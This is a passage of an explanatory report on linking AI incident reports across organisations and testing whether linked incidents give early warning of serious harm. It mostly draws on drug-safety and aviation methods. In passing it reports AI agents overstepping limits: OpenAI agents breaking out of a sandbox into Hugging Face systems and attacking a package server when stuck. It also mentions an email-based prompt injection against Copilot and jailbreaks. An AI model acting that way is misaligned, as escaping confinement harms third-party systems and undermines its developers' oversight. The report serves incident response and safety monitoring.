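The practices also help link events inside a company. After an incident, investigators should check whether similar agents were involved or whether the same controls had failed elsewhere. They should keep logs that agents can't alter, and rerun the recorded incident to check that new controls would have caught it. They should also share timelines and transcripts with the affected organisations. OpenAI and Hugging Face made their match by exchanging details in a similar way.

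But the definition leaves out actions that an attacker caused, for example by hiding malicious instructions on a web page. An agent manipulated this way may have the same excessive permissions as one that acts on its own. An engineer would want to link the two incidents by that shared weakness, even though only the one without an attacker is a control incident.

In TechRadar, an executive at the security company Mitiga makes a similar complaint on behalf of victims. The practices recommend monitoring the model, its surrounding software, the computer and the network, but do not list the accounts and access tokens that agents use on other companies' systems. Records of those tokens would be valuable because the receiving company keeps its own copy, which the agent cannot access. Mitiga sells security services, so the executive has an interest in the recommendation, but the July match did depend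 partly on credentials and an account that both companies could recognise.

After meeting their legal duties, developers can voluntarily send details of control incidents and near misses to the NSA and to NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CAISSI may not be ready to make much use of them. It is allocated $10 million a year, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which critics fear could politicise its findings.

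The White House is also planning a reporting process. Its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted a charter on 15 October that gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. Emil Michael, a senior defence official, is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) and other problems. The task force's leaders warned companies against late notification but did not discuss new laws or rules at their first meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

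By November they were also discussing incentives. Shorouk News, citing Bloomberg, reported that task force officials urged federal agencies to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension. Michael described progress on national standards for developers' incident reports, according to the CNA article *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The article also said that a 2015 law protecting companies when they share information about cyber threats was due to expire in December.

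The government and several developers agreed on more deadlines on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies are to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The published milestones did not include a date for the reporting system.

NIST is considering dividing its incident guidance into one part for cybersecurity incidents and another for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The Hugging Face breach belongs in both. If organisations keep separate files for the two parts, the files will need to refer to each other, or the same breach may look like two unrelated events.

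### Fields and identifiers that connect files

A regulator with permission to compare reports would still struggle if each one described events differently. The OECD has tried to solve this with a common framework. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, started with 88 possible fields from four existing systems. They kept ten that appeared in at least three of the systems and added 19 others that supplied important details, for a total of 29.

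Only seven items on the form are compulsory: a title, a description, the AI system's relation to the incident, information about the person reporting it, supporting material, the severity, and the type of harm. Severity can be "hazard", so the form can be used to report events that did no damage.

The optional fields include the date, the country, the name and version of the AI system, and the organisations that developed or deployed it. These details would be the most useful for connecting two records. The type of harm is compulsory, but it is a much weaker clue to a shared cause. In the invented customer-service agent case, the hotel and the retailer could both submit complete reports without naming the vendor.

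It makes sense for so many fields to be optional, because anyone can submit the form and a victim may not know which model a company used. But Perset and colleagues allow other reporting systems to make more fields compulsory. A regulator could require the developer, version and date from companies, which should know them, while leaving those fields optional for the public. The framework also has no field for a related incident's reference number, so someone who knows of a connection would have to explain it in free text.

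In software security, analysts can connect related attacks through the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, which gives each publicly known software flaw a number. Companies worldwide use that number in their alerts and repair notes. If two hospitals report attacks through the same numbered flaw, an analyst immediately knows that the attacks share at least one cause.

An AI reporting system would need several kinds of identifier to make different kinds of links between reports. An incident number would show that two reports concern the same event. A number for a fault or a recurring behaviour would connect different events with a shared cause. Identifiers for the model version and the individual agent would help with both kinds of links and let outsiders trace an agent's actions to its operator.

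The flaw in JFrog's package server could have a CVE number and a patch, but the agents' tendency to attack the server when they got stuck had neither. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs makes this point in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, where he argues that agent failures are often behavioural and vary from one run to the next. He also thinks near misses would be SAFE's most valuable material, because nobody publishes an agent's failed attempt to cross a boundary.

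Numbers assigned to behaviours would therefore be less precise than CVE numbers. A category such as "agent seeks internet access after a task fails" could connect OpenAI's incidents in May and July, but it would also include many harmless attempts. Numbering the failed controls might work better. An engineer can check for and remove a flaw such as "sandbox can reach an internet-connected package server", even if the next agent exploits it differently.

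Common reporting forms would also help. FLARE-AI, an open-source system with a working demonstration, is meant to make it easier for researchers to report flaws and incidents, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. Participants at a NIST workshop in May also called for common formats and consistent terms, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

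### Matching records without revealing them

Companies can compare encoded identifiers to check whether their records match without showing each other the records. A hash function turns any text into a fixed-length code, and the same text always gives the same code. If OpenAI and Hugging Face had each hashed the server name in their logs, the codes would have matched without either company sending the name.

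IETF's *SCITT-Refusal-Events* (2026), an individual's draft for an internet standard, would give every request to an AI system a unique event number and store a hash of the prompt instead of the prompt itself. This protects the user, but an investigator could not recover the original words from the hash. A system for studying incidents would also need to store the original prompt securely.

Plain hashes are also easy to reverse when there are few possible inputs. IPv4, the older internet addressing system, has about 4.3 billion addresses. A computer that calculates a billion hashes a second could try them all in just over four seconds and find the one that matches the published hash. Trying every model version on a list would take far less time.

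Private set intersection avoids publishing codes that an outsider can test in this way. One version works as follows:

1. Both companies turn an identifier into a number, h, using the same public method.
2. OpenAI chooses a secret number, a, and Hugging Face chooses another, b.
3. OpenAI calculates hᵃ and sends the result. Hugging Face calculates hᵇ and sends that.
4. Each company applies its own secret number to the code it received. Because (hᵃ)ᵇ = (hᵇ)ᵃ, matching identifiers produce the same final code.

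The companies use only the remainder after dividing by a very large prime number, which makes it impractical to work backwards to h. In a toy example with the prime 23, where h is 3, a is 5 and b is 7, OpenAI sends 13 and Hugging Face sends 2. OpenAI then turns 2 into 9 and Hugging Face turns 13 into 9, so the codes match. In practice, each company would submit many identifiers and learn only which ones they had in common.

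Encoded matching would suit server names, access tokens and account numbers. It would not work directly for descriptions, because "agent deleted accounts" and "assistant wiped customer profiles" would produce unrelated codes. "GPT-6.2 Astra" and "GPT 6.2 Astra" would also fail to match unless both companies wrote the name the same way before encoding it. The method can link many reports of the same event and some incidents involving the same product, but someone would still have to read the records to establish a shared cause.

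If Hugging Face learned through a match that OpenAI had the attacker's server name in its logs, it would have good reason to suspect OpenAI, even if the protocol kept everything else secret. Companies would therefore need to agree in advance who learns of a match and what happens next. They would also need to limit how many identifiers each participant can check, because a dishonest one could submit thousands of likely identifiers to find out what was in another company's files.

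### Anonymity and linking

Anonymity encourages people to report, but it removes the details that link reports. NASA's system removes identities before others see a report, according to TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines*. If SAFE removed the developer, model version and server names in the same way, an outside researcher could not tell whether ten reports described ten events or one.

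A custodian could reduce the conflict by linking the reports before removing the names. It would hold the full reports, compare them, and publish only the findings. But new evidence can arrive months later, and a custodian that had already destroyed the identifiers could not connect it to the earlier reports.

A shared exchange could replace the name of each company and model with a random code and keep the key in a separate, secure file. Researchers could then see that "developer 7" had reported the same fault three times, but not which company it was. The codes would hide identities better in aviation, which has many thousands of pilots, than among the few companies that build frontier models. For example, anyone who had read the news would recognize OpenAI in a report that developer 7's agents had broken into a platform for sharing AI models in July 2026.

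Linking can also make a report more damaging to the company that filed it. A single near miss may look like bad luck, but a documented connection to two earlier ones is evidence that the company could have foreseen the next. That connection would be useful both to safety engineers and to a lawyer for someone harmed later. If exchanges produce such links without settling who may use them in court, companies will have a reason to describe each event too vaguely to be linked.

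## How far linked incidents can serve as early warnings

Companies have little reason to take on the legal risk of linking their reports unless the links help someone prevent harm. To do that, a warning has to leave enough time to act, be right often enough that people keep heeding it, and reach someone with the authority to respond. Analysts at NASA's aviation reporting system noticed that skilled pilots had almost lost control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, even though they were following at the prescribed distance. According to Tamuz, the information did not reach the right officials at the FAA, and nobody took corrective action until after several accidents.

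### How often an alarm is right

Suppose analysts have linked AI incidents by shared cause into 1,000 clusters, and serious harm will follow five of them within a year. An alarm catches 80% of those five and wrongly flags 5% of the other 995.

| | Serious harm follows | No serious harm follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 4 | 50 | 54 |
| No alarm | 1 | 945 | 946 |

Only four of the 54 alarms (about 7%) are correct, mainly because serious harm is rare, so even a small error rate among the harmless clusters produces many more false alarms than correct ones. Catching all five harmful clusters would raise the figure only to 9%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 29%.

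A 7% chance of serious harm is still about 15 times the chance for a cluster picked at random. Whether it justifies a response depends on what the response costs. If a serious harm costs $5 million, the expected loss per alarm is about $370,000. An investigation that costs $20,000 and prevents half of such harms is therefore well worth doing, but suspending a product at a cost of $1 million is not.

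The investigation can also narrow the list. Suppose investigators who read the logs confirm 90% of the correct alarms and dismiss 90% of the false ones. About nine alarms would remain, and 42% of them would be correct. The expected loss per alarm would be about $2.1 million, so suspending the product could now make sense. Someone with only public reports can't do this second check, and would have to pass all 54 alarms to companies that might not welcome them.

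### Counts without denominators

A rise in the number of reported incidents is ambiguous as a warning. If reports of AI harm double in a year, the systems may be failing more often, people may be detecting or reporting more of the failures, or companies may have deployed twice as many systems. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, argues that nobody can tell these explanations apart without a denominator, the number of opportunities for harm.

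Self-driving cars are the main AI systems for which regulators can calculate an incident rate. They can divide crashes by miles driven, then compare companies or years. For deepfakes, nobody knows how many synthetic images and recordings people make, how many people see them, or which of these numbers to use in calculating a rate. A rise in reported deepfakes could mean that the threat is growing or that journalists have become more interested in it.

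Even where counting is possible, the incident rate depends on the denominator. For health care, Santoro considers three denominators, which are model outputs, clinical decisions that follow an AI recommendation, and patient visits in which an AI system is active. With invented figures, if ten patients came to harm over a million outputs, 50,000 decisions and 10,000 visits, the rate would be one in 100,000 outputs, one in 5,000 decisions or one in 1,000 visits.

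Santoro advises the research group MIT FutureTech, the non-profit Arcadia Impact and AIID on a joint project that tries to estimate such rates from public sources. TIME reports that the project's framework borrows techniques from disease surveillance. Epidemiologists also have to work with incomplete reports from populations of unknown size.

In the project's method, as Mengesha and colleagues describe it, an analyst first specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates the harm and the exposure for two periods and checks which grew faster. If no public source supports even a rough estimate, the analyst can ask experts or leave the question unclassified.

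The AI Incident Database (AIID) had two incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025 that involved American users asking chatbots for support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. This sixfold rise is a poor measure of how the danger changed. Over the same period, the number of these conversations rose from an estimated 4 million to 12 million, and the number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from an estimated 2.4 million to 4 million. Total harm therefore increased, but the rate fell from 60% to 33%.

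That fall depends heavily on OpenAI's own figures. Mengesha and colleagues had no comparable data for other companies, so they assumed that every chatbot gave undesirable answers as often as OpenAI estimated its own models did. They calculated the harm by multiplying the number of conversations by that share, so the fall in the rate is essentially the improvement OpenAI reported for its own models. When they allowed for errors in their estimates, the probability that exposure had grown while the rate fell was only 59%.

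The researchers could not classify the trend for cyberattacks and deepfake scams, because attackers do not report how often they try. They also acknowledge that the method will not identify new ways for AI to cause harm. It is better suited to checking whether a known danger is growing than to spotting the first signs of an unfamiliar one.

### A ratio that needs no denominator

Drug regulators receive reports of suspected side effects without knowing how many people took each drug. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, used reports from the UK's Yellow Card scheme to develop a way round this. The proportional reporting ratio compares the share of reports about one drug that mention a particular side effect with the share for other drugs:

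PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

To apply this to AI, let a be the number of reports that one model deleted files, and b the number of reports about its other faults. Let c and d be the same counts for all other models. If 20 of 200 reports about the first model concern deleted files, compared with 30 of 1,500 about the others, the shares are 10% and 2%, and the ratio is 5.

Tracking the share of reports that involve deleted files doesn't require knowing how many users a model has. If that share is 10% and the number of users doubles, reports of deleted files and of other faults should both roughly double, so the share should stay at about 10%.

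But the ratio does not measure how dangerous a model is. A model that has every type of failure ten times as often as its rivals would have the same share of each type as they do, and so a ratio of 1. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses* warns that such comparisons generally cannot establish a cause, show how common a side effect is or rank drugs by risk.

EU regulators used to flag a drug and side effect if there were at least three reports and the lower end of the ratio's 95% confidence interval was above 1. They later raised the minimum to five reports. In the AI example the interval runs from about 2.9 to 8.6, so the model would be flagged under either rule. A flag is only a reason for an expert to look more closely. *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions* (Grundmark, Holmberg and colleagues, 2014) reports that most flags are noise. Many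 are due to chance, side effects doctors already know about, or symptoms of the disease the drug treats.

Grundmark and colleagues reduced this noise by comparing drugs for diabetes or prostate disease only with other drugs for the same condition. This removed up to 63% of the false flags that came from the disease itself. For three of the four drugs, it found at least as many known side effects as the usual method, and for the fourth it missed one of the twelve that the usual method found. Comparing drugs only within the same chemical class worked badly and detected no known side effects of the diabetes drug metformin.

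An analyst of AI incidents would face the same choice of comparison group. Compared with all AI systems, almost any coding agent would have a high ratio for deleted files, because most chatbots have no files to delete. Other agents that can edit files would be a fairer comparison. But if the analyst compared an agent only with others built on the same model, a fault in that model could affect them all and go unnoticed.

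Publicity can change the ratio even when the risk stays the same. Suppose a news story about the deletions prompts 20 more users of the first model to report the same fault. The model now has 40 such reports out of 220, and the ratio rises from 5 to about 9. If the story is instead about a competitor and prompts 90 reports of deletions by other models, the ratio falls to about 1.3. The confidence interval would then include 1, so the first model would lose its flag.

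Evidence from drug safety is mixed on how often publicity increases reports. French doctors and others reported no cases of heart-valve disease with the drug pergolide before a safety alert, and 63 afterwards. But *Existence of Notoriety Bias in FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) Database* examined 31 drugs before and after American safety alerts or label changes, and found that the reporting ratio rose for 14 and fell for 17. It concluded that alerts did not cause over-reporting in that database. However, an average can hide large changes for individual drugs, and databases built from news stories are probably more sensitive to publicity than those that receive reports directly from doctors and drug companies.

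### How well drug-safety signals predict harm

The European Medicines Agency funded a study of whether these ratios could have given earlier warnings. The study, *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010), applied the method to old reports and compared its flags with the dates when regulators had noticed each problem. Between September 2003 and March 2007, regulators added 405 medically important side effects to the official information for 191 products.

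| When the ratio flagged the side effect | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before regulators noticed it | 217 | 54% |
| After regulators noticed it | 79 | 20% |
| Not during the study | 109 | 27% |

The 217 early flags came an average of 2.45 years ahead. The method also produced 1,561 flags that needed an expert's assessment, or 7.2 for each side effect it caught early. The hypothetical AI alarm required more than 13 investigations for each correct warning. But regulators would have missed many problems if they had relied on the method alone, and the study recommends using it alongside others.

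The researchers ran the method on past data, so nobody had to decide what to do about a flag when it appeared. A later study, *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022), tracked how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handled 603 potential problems that it had identified from reports and announced between 2008 and 2019. By December 2021 the agency had resolved 413 of them, and 78% of those had led to regulatory action, usually a change to the drug's label.

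A label change doesn't prove that the drug caused the harm. Among signals from 2014 and 2015, the study found relevant published research on 57 resolved cases, and that research supported the FDA's action in only 17. The FDA may have had unpublished evidence for the rest. The 78% also applies only to the signals the FDA announced, about 48 in a typical year, and not to every unusual ratio in its database.

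Signals that researchers find outside the regulatory system have a much weaker record. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* (Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja, 2024) traced 56 suspected new side effects that other researchers had published after analysing reports of adverse drug reactions. It found that only one had been tested, in a study that found no association. Most of the 56 could still be genuine or false, because nobody had tested them.

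Loke and colleagues explain that false signals are easy to produce because anyone can quickly run hundreds of comparisons on a public database. An analyst who checked 50 AI models for 20 faults each would make 1,000 comparisons. Even if every model had the same faults, about 25 comparisons would pass the confidence-interval test by chance, provided there were enough reports for the test to work as intended.

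A stricter threshold would remove some false alarms but also miss some real problems. When Grundmark and colleagues raised the minimum number of reports from three to five, they had 14% to 36% fewer flags to assess but missed 5% to 20% of the known side effects. *Choosing thresholds for statistical signal detection with the proportional reporting ratio* similarly found that stricter thresholds gave fewer false alarms but caused important losses.

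The ratio is therefore useful to a regulator whose staff can assess each flag and demand more evidence. People who study public AI databases are more like the outside researchers, whose signals mostly led to nothing. Unless developers agree to check their logs when an analyst finds an unusual pattern, better statistics will mainly produce more unanswered questions.

### Whether minor failures forecast serious ones

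The idea that small accidents predict large ones goes back to Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance official. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, there were 29 that caused minor injuries and 300 that caused none. Tamuz notes that engineers in the nuclear and chemical industries have long assumed that only chance separates a near accident from a real one. If that were always true, a company could prevent disasters by reducing its minor accidents and use their number to forecast the next disaster.

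Critics reject both the ratio and that conclusion. The safety engineer Fred Manuele pointed out that nobody can check Heinrich's figures, because his original records are no longer available. A fixed ratio also combines largely unrelated accidents. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. An independent panel later found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that its industrial processes were safe. Those rates mostly reflected everyday accidents, such as falls, which have different causes from an explosion.

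Analysts can make the same mistake with AI. Suppose a company's agents cause 1,000 minor failures a year, of which 900 are wrong refunds and 100 are deletions of data that staff can restore. Only the deletions lead to serious harm. If the company fixes 90% of the refund errors, its minor failures fall by 81%, but its chance of serious harm stays the same. An analyst who counted only the deletions would have expected no improvement.

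Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf tested in 2004 whether near misses and accidents share causes, using incidents from British railways. They found that most types of cause were about as common among near misses as among accidents with damage or injuries. This gives some support for learning from near misses that have the same cause as a feared accident, but it doesn't provide a ratio for predicting when the accident will happen. The nuclear programme's scores have the same limitation, since the event that most resembled Three Mile Island was not among the highest-scoring ones.

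A similar test for AI would need reliable information about causes, which public records seldom contain. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) note in *From Incidents to Insights* that AIID's editors have asked developers and the organisations that use their systems for public responses, which could supply technical details. Only 5.8% of new incidents have received a response since the editors began asking.

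The Agent Incident Registry may be a better place to start. Of its 487 records, 285 are research demonstrations or responsibly disclosed weaknesses, and only five of those involved actual harm. For example, researchers showed in June 2025 that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but Kumar and colleagues found no documented harm to a customer. Researchers could follow these 285 cases to see which weaknesses later led to real incidents, and how often, at least among publicly known cases.

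### Hindsight, news coverage and changing models

People also overestimate how clear a warning was once they know what followed. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between Britain and the Gurkhas. Those who were told how the war ended rated that outcome as more likely than those who were not, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know. Anyone who reads about OpenAI's message board after the Hugging Face breach is prone to the same bias.

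Searching backwards from an accident can also make a warning sign look more reliable than it is. After an aircraft accident, NASA's analysts routinely look for earlier near accidents in similar conditions, which is a good way to find possible causes. But an analyst who did this for the five serious harms in the invented example would find that four of them had a warning sign, and would miss the 50 clusters where the same sign was not followed by serious harm.

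Heavy news coverage can also distort the figures. Richards and colleagues found that each incident in AIID had between one and 58 reports, so an analyst who calculated the proportional reporting ratio from articles instead of merged incidents could count one widely reported deletion up to 58 times.

The Agent Incident Registry shows how much the choice of sources can affect the measured rate of harm. Kumar and colleagues found actual harm in 24% of the cases where a generative AI system had itself taken the action. The share rose to 31% when they excluded the largest source, and to 40% when they excluded the ten largest. It rose because many of the excluded records came from security researchers, who usually demonstrate a weakness without harming anyone.

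Among the same cases in the registry, 54% of those with fully autonomous systems involved actual harm, compared with 8% each for assistants and systems that need a person's approval. This gap would be a strong warning sign if the three groups were comparable, but the approval group contains only two records of real-world attacks or spontaneous failures, the categories in which harm usually appears. The gap may therefore reflect how people found the cases as much as the danger of autonomy.

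An average lead of 2.45 years is useful to drug regulators, but many AI models will be out of service by then. OpenAI had about two months between the first notes on its agents' message board and the breach, so only a search that ran every few days could have given a warning in time.

Short model lifetimes also spread reports of the same fault across versions. Suppose a fault is reported twice in each of four successive versions. An analyst who needs three reports to flag a fault, and who treats each version separately, would never flag this one despite eight reports in total. Combining the versions would reveal the pattern, but might also group a fault the developer had already fixed with a different one. The safest solution is to store the model version with each report and search both within and across versions.

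### Warnings that look false because someone acted

A successful warning can look like a false alarm because the harm is prevented. Suppose developers respond to the 54 alarms in the invented example and prevent three of the four serious harms. Someone who later checked which alarms were followed by serious harm would find only one, an accuracy of about 2%. The company might then shut down the programme even though it had worked.

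Judging an alarm only by whether harm followed penalises successful prevention, but the FDA study's measure rewards overreaction. It counts a signal as productive if the agency acted on it, so an unnecessary label change would count in the signal's favour.

Investigators can reduce both errors by recording whether they found the suspected fault and what anyone changed as a result. An AI developer can then rerun the original model with the old controls, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, to see whether the failure would probably have happened again. Rerunning works better for an agent's failure in a test environment than for harm that depended on how a particular person reacted.

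For minor faults, researchers could send alerts to some companies immediately and to others a month later, choosing the groups at random. If the companies alerted immediately had fewer failures during that month, the alerts probably helped. It would be wrong to delay a warning about serious harm for the sake of an experiment.

Alerts can also seem more accurate than they were. An alert may prompt developers to search their logs and find older incidents, as OpenAI's disclosure did in July, and a careless scorer might count those as correct predictions. Scorers should count only events that begin after an alert.

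### How to test warnings before harm occurs

Nobody appears to have published a prospective test of whether linked AI incidents predict serious harm. In July 2026, Sidhu and colleagues still listed identifying signs of emerging risks, particularly new kinds of failure, as an open problem for forecasters. Forecasting is already established in epidemiology, aviation, cybersecurity and shipping. Some people have projected how many incidents AIID will record in future years, but developers can't tell from a total which fault to fix.

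A prospective test could work as follows:

1. **Publish the rules.** The organisers define a serious harm, decide how to link incidents, and set the threshold for an alert before they see any results.
2. **Freeze the data.** On a fixed date, they save a copy of every database that they plan to use.
3. **Issue the alerts.** Each alert names the suspected fault, the systems affected and the harm expected within 12 months, with a probability. The organisers send it to the developers at once and leave a dated copy with an independent body.
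4. **Wait for late discoveries.** After the 12 months, they allow at least another eight for incidents to surface, since Anthropic took six to eight months to find one of its own.
5. **Judge the outcomes.** People who don't know which clusters received alerts decide where serious harm followed from the same cause.
6. **Score the alerts.** The organisers report how many alerts were right, how many harms they missed, how much notice they gave and how much work they caused.

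Freezing the data matters because AIID's editors add details to old entries as they learn more. By the time a fault has caused a disaster, the entry for an earlier incident may describe that fault much more clearly than it did at first. A language model can also introduce hindsight if its training data includes news of the disaster. Researchers could run a quicker test on old copies of the databases, but they would need a model trained before the harms occurred.

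The organisers should also compare their alerts with a simple baseline. If they issue 54 alerts, they should check whether choosing the 54 clusters with the most incidents would have worked as well. Otherwise a complicated system might get credit for predicting that the most common failures will continue.

The biggest obstacle is the small number of serious harms. If an alarm caught four out of five, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from 28% to 99%, so researchers would learn very little from the result. To measure an 80% success rate to within about ten percentage points, they would need around 62 serious harms. At five serious harms for every 1,000 clusters, they would need more than 12,000 clusters, but the three main public databases together contain only 9,001 incidents since 2016.

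Researchers could first test whether linked incidents predict something more common than serious harm, such as the same fault appearing at a second organisation within six months. They would get an answer sooner and from fewer clusters. This would show whether their links identify faults that recur, but not yet whether those faults lead to serious harm.

Developers could run a larger test on their own logs. They know how many times each model has run, so they could calculate real failure rates instead of relying on the proportional reporting ratio, and they could examine the cause of each failure. But they would have an interest in a good result, so an outside organisation such as METR could hold and score the dated alerts to prevent a company from quietly discarding alerts that proved wrong.
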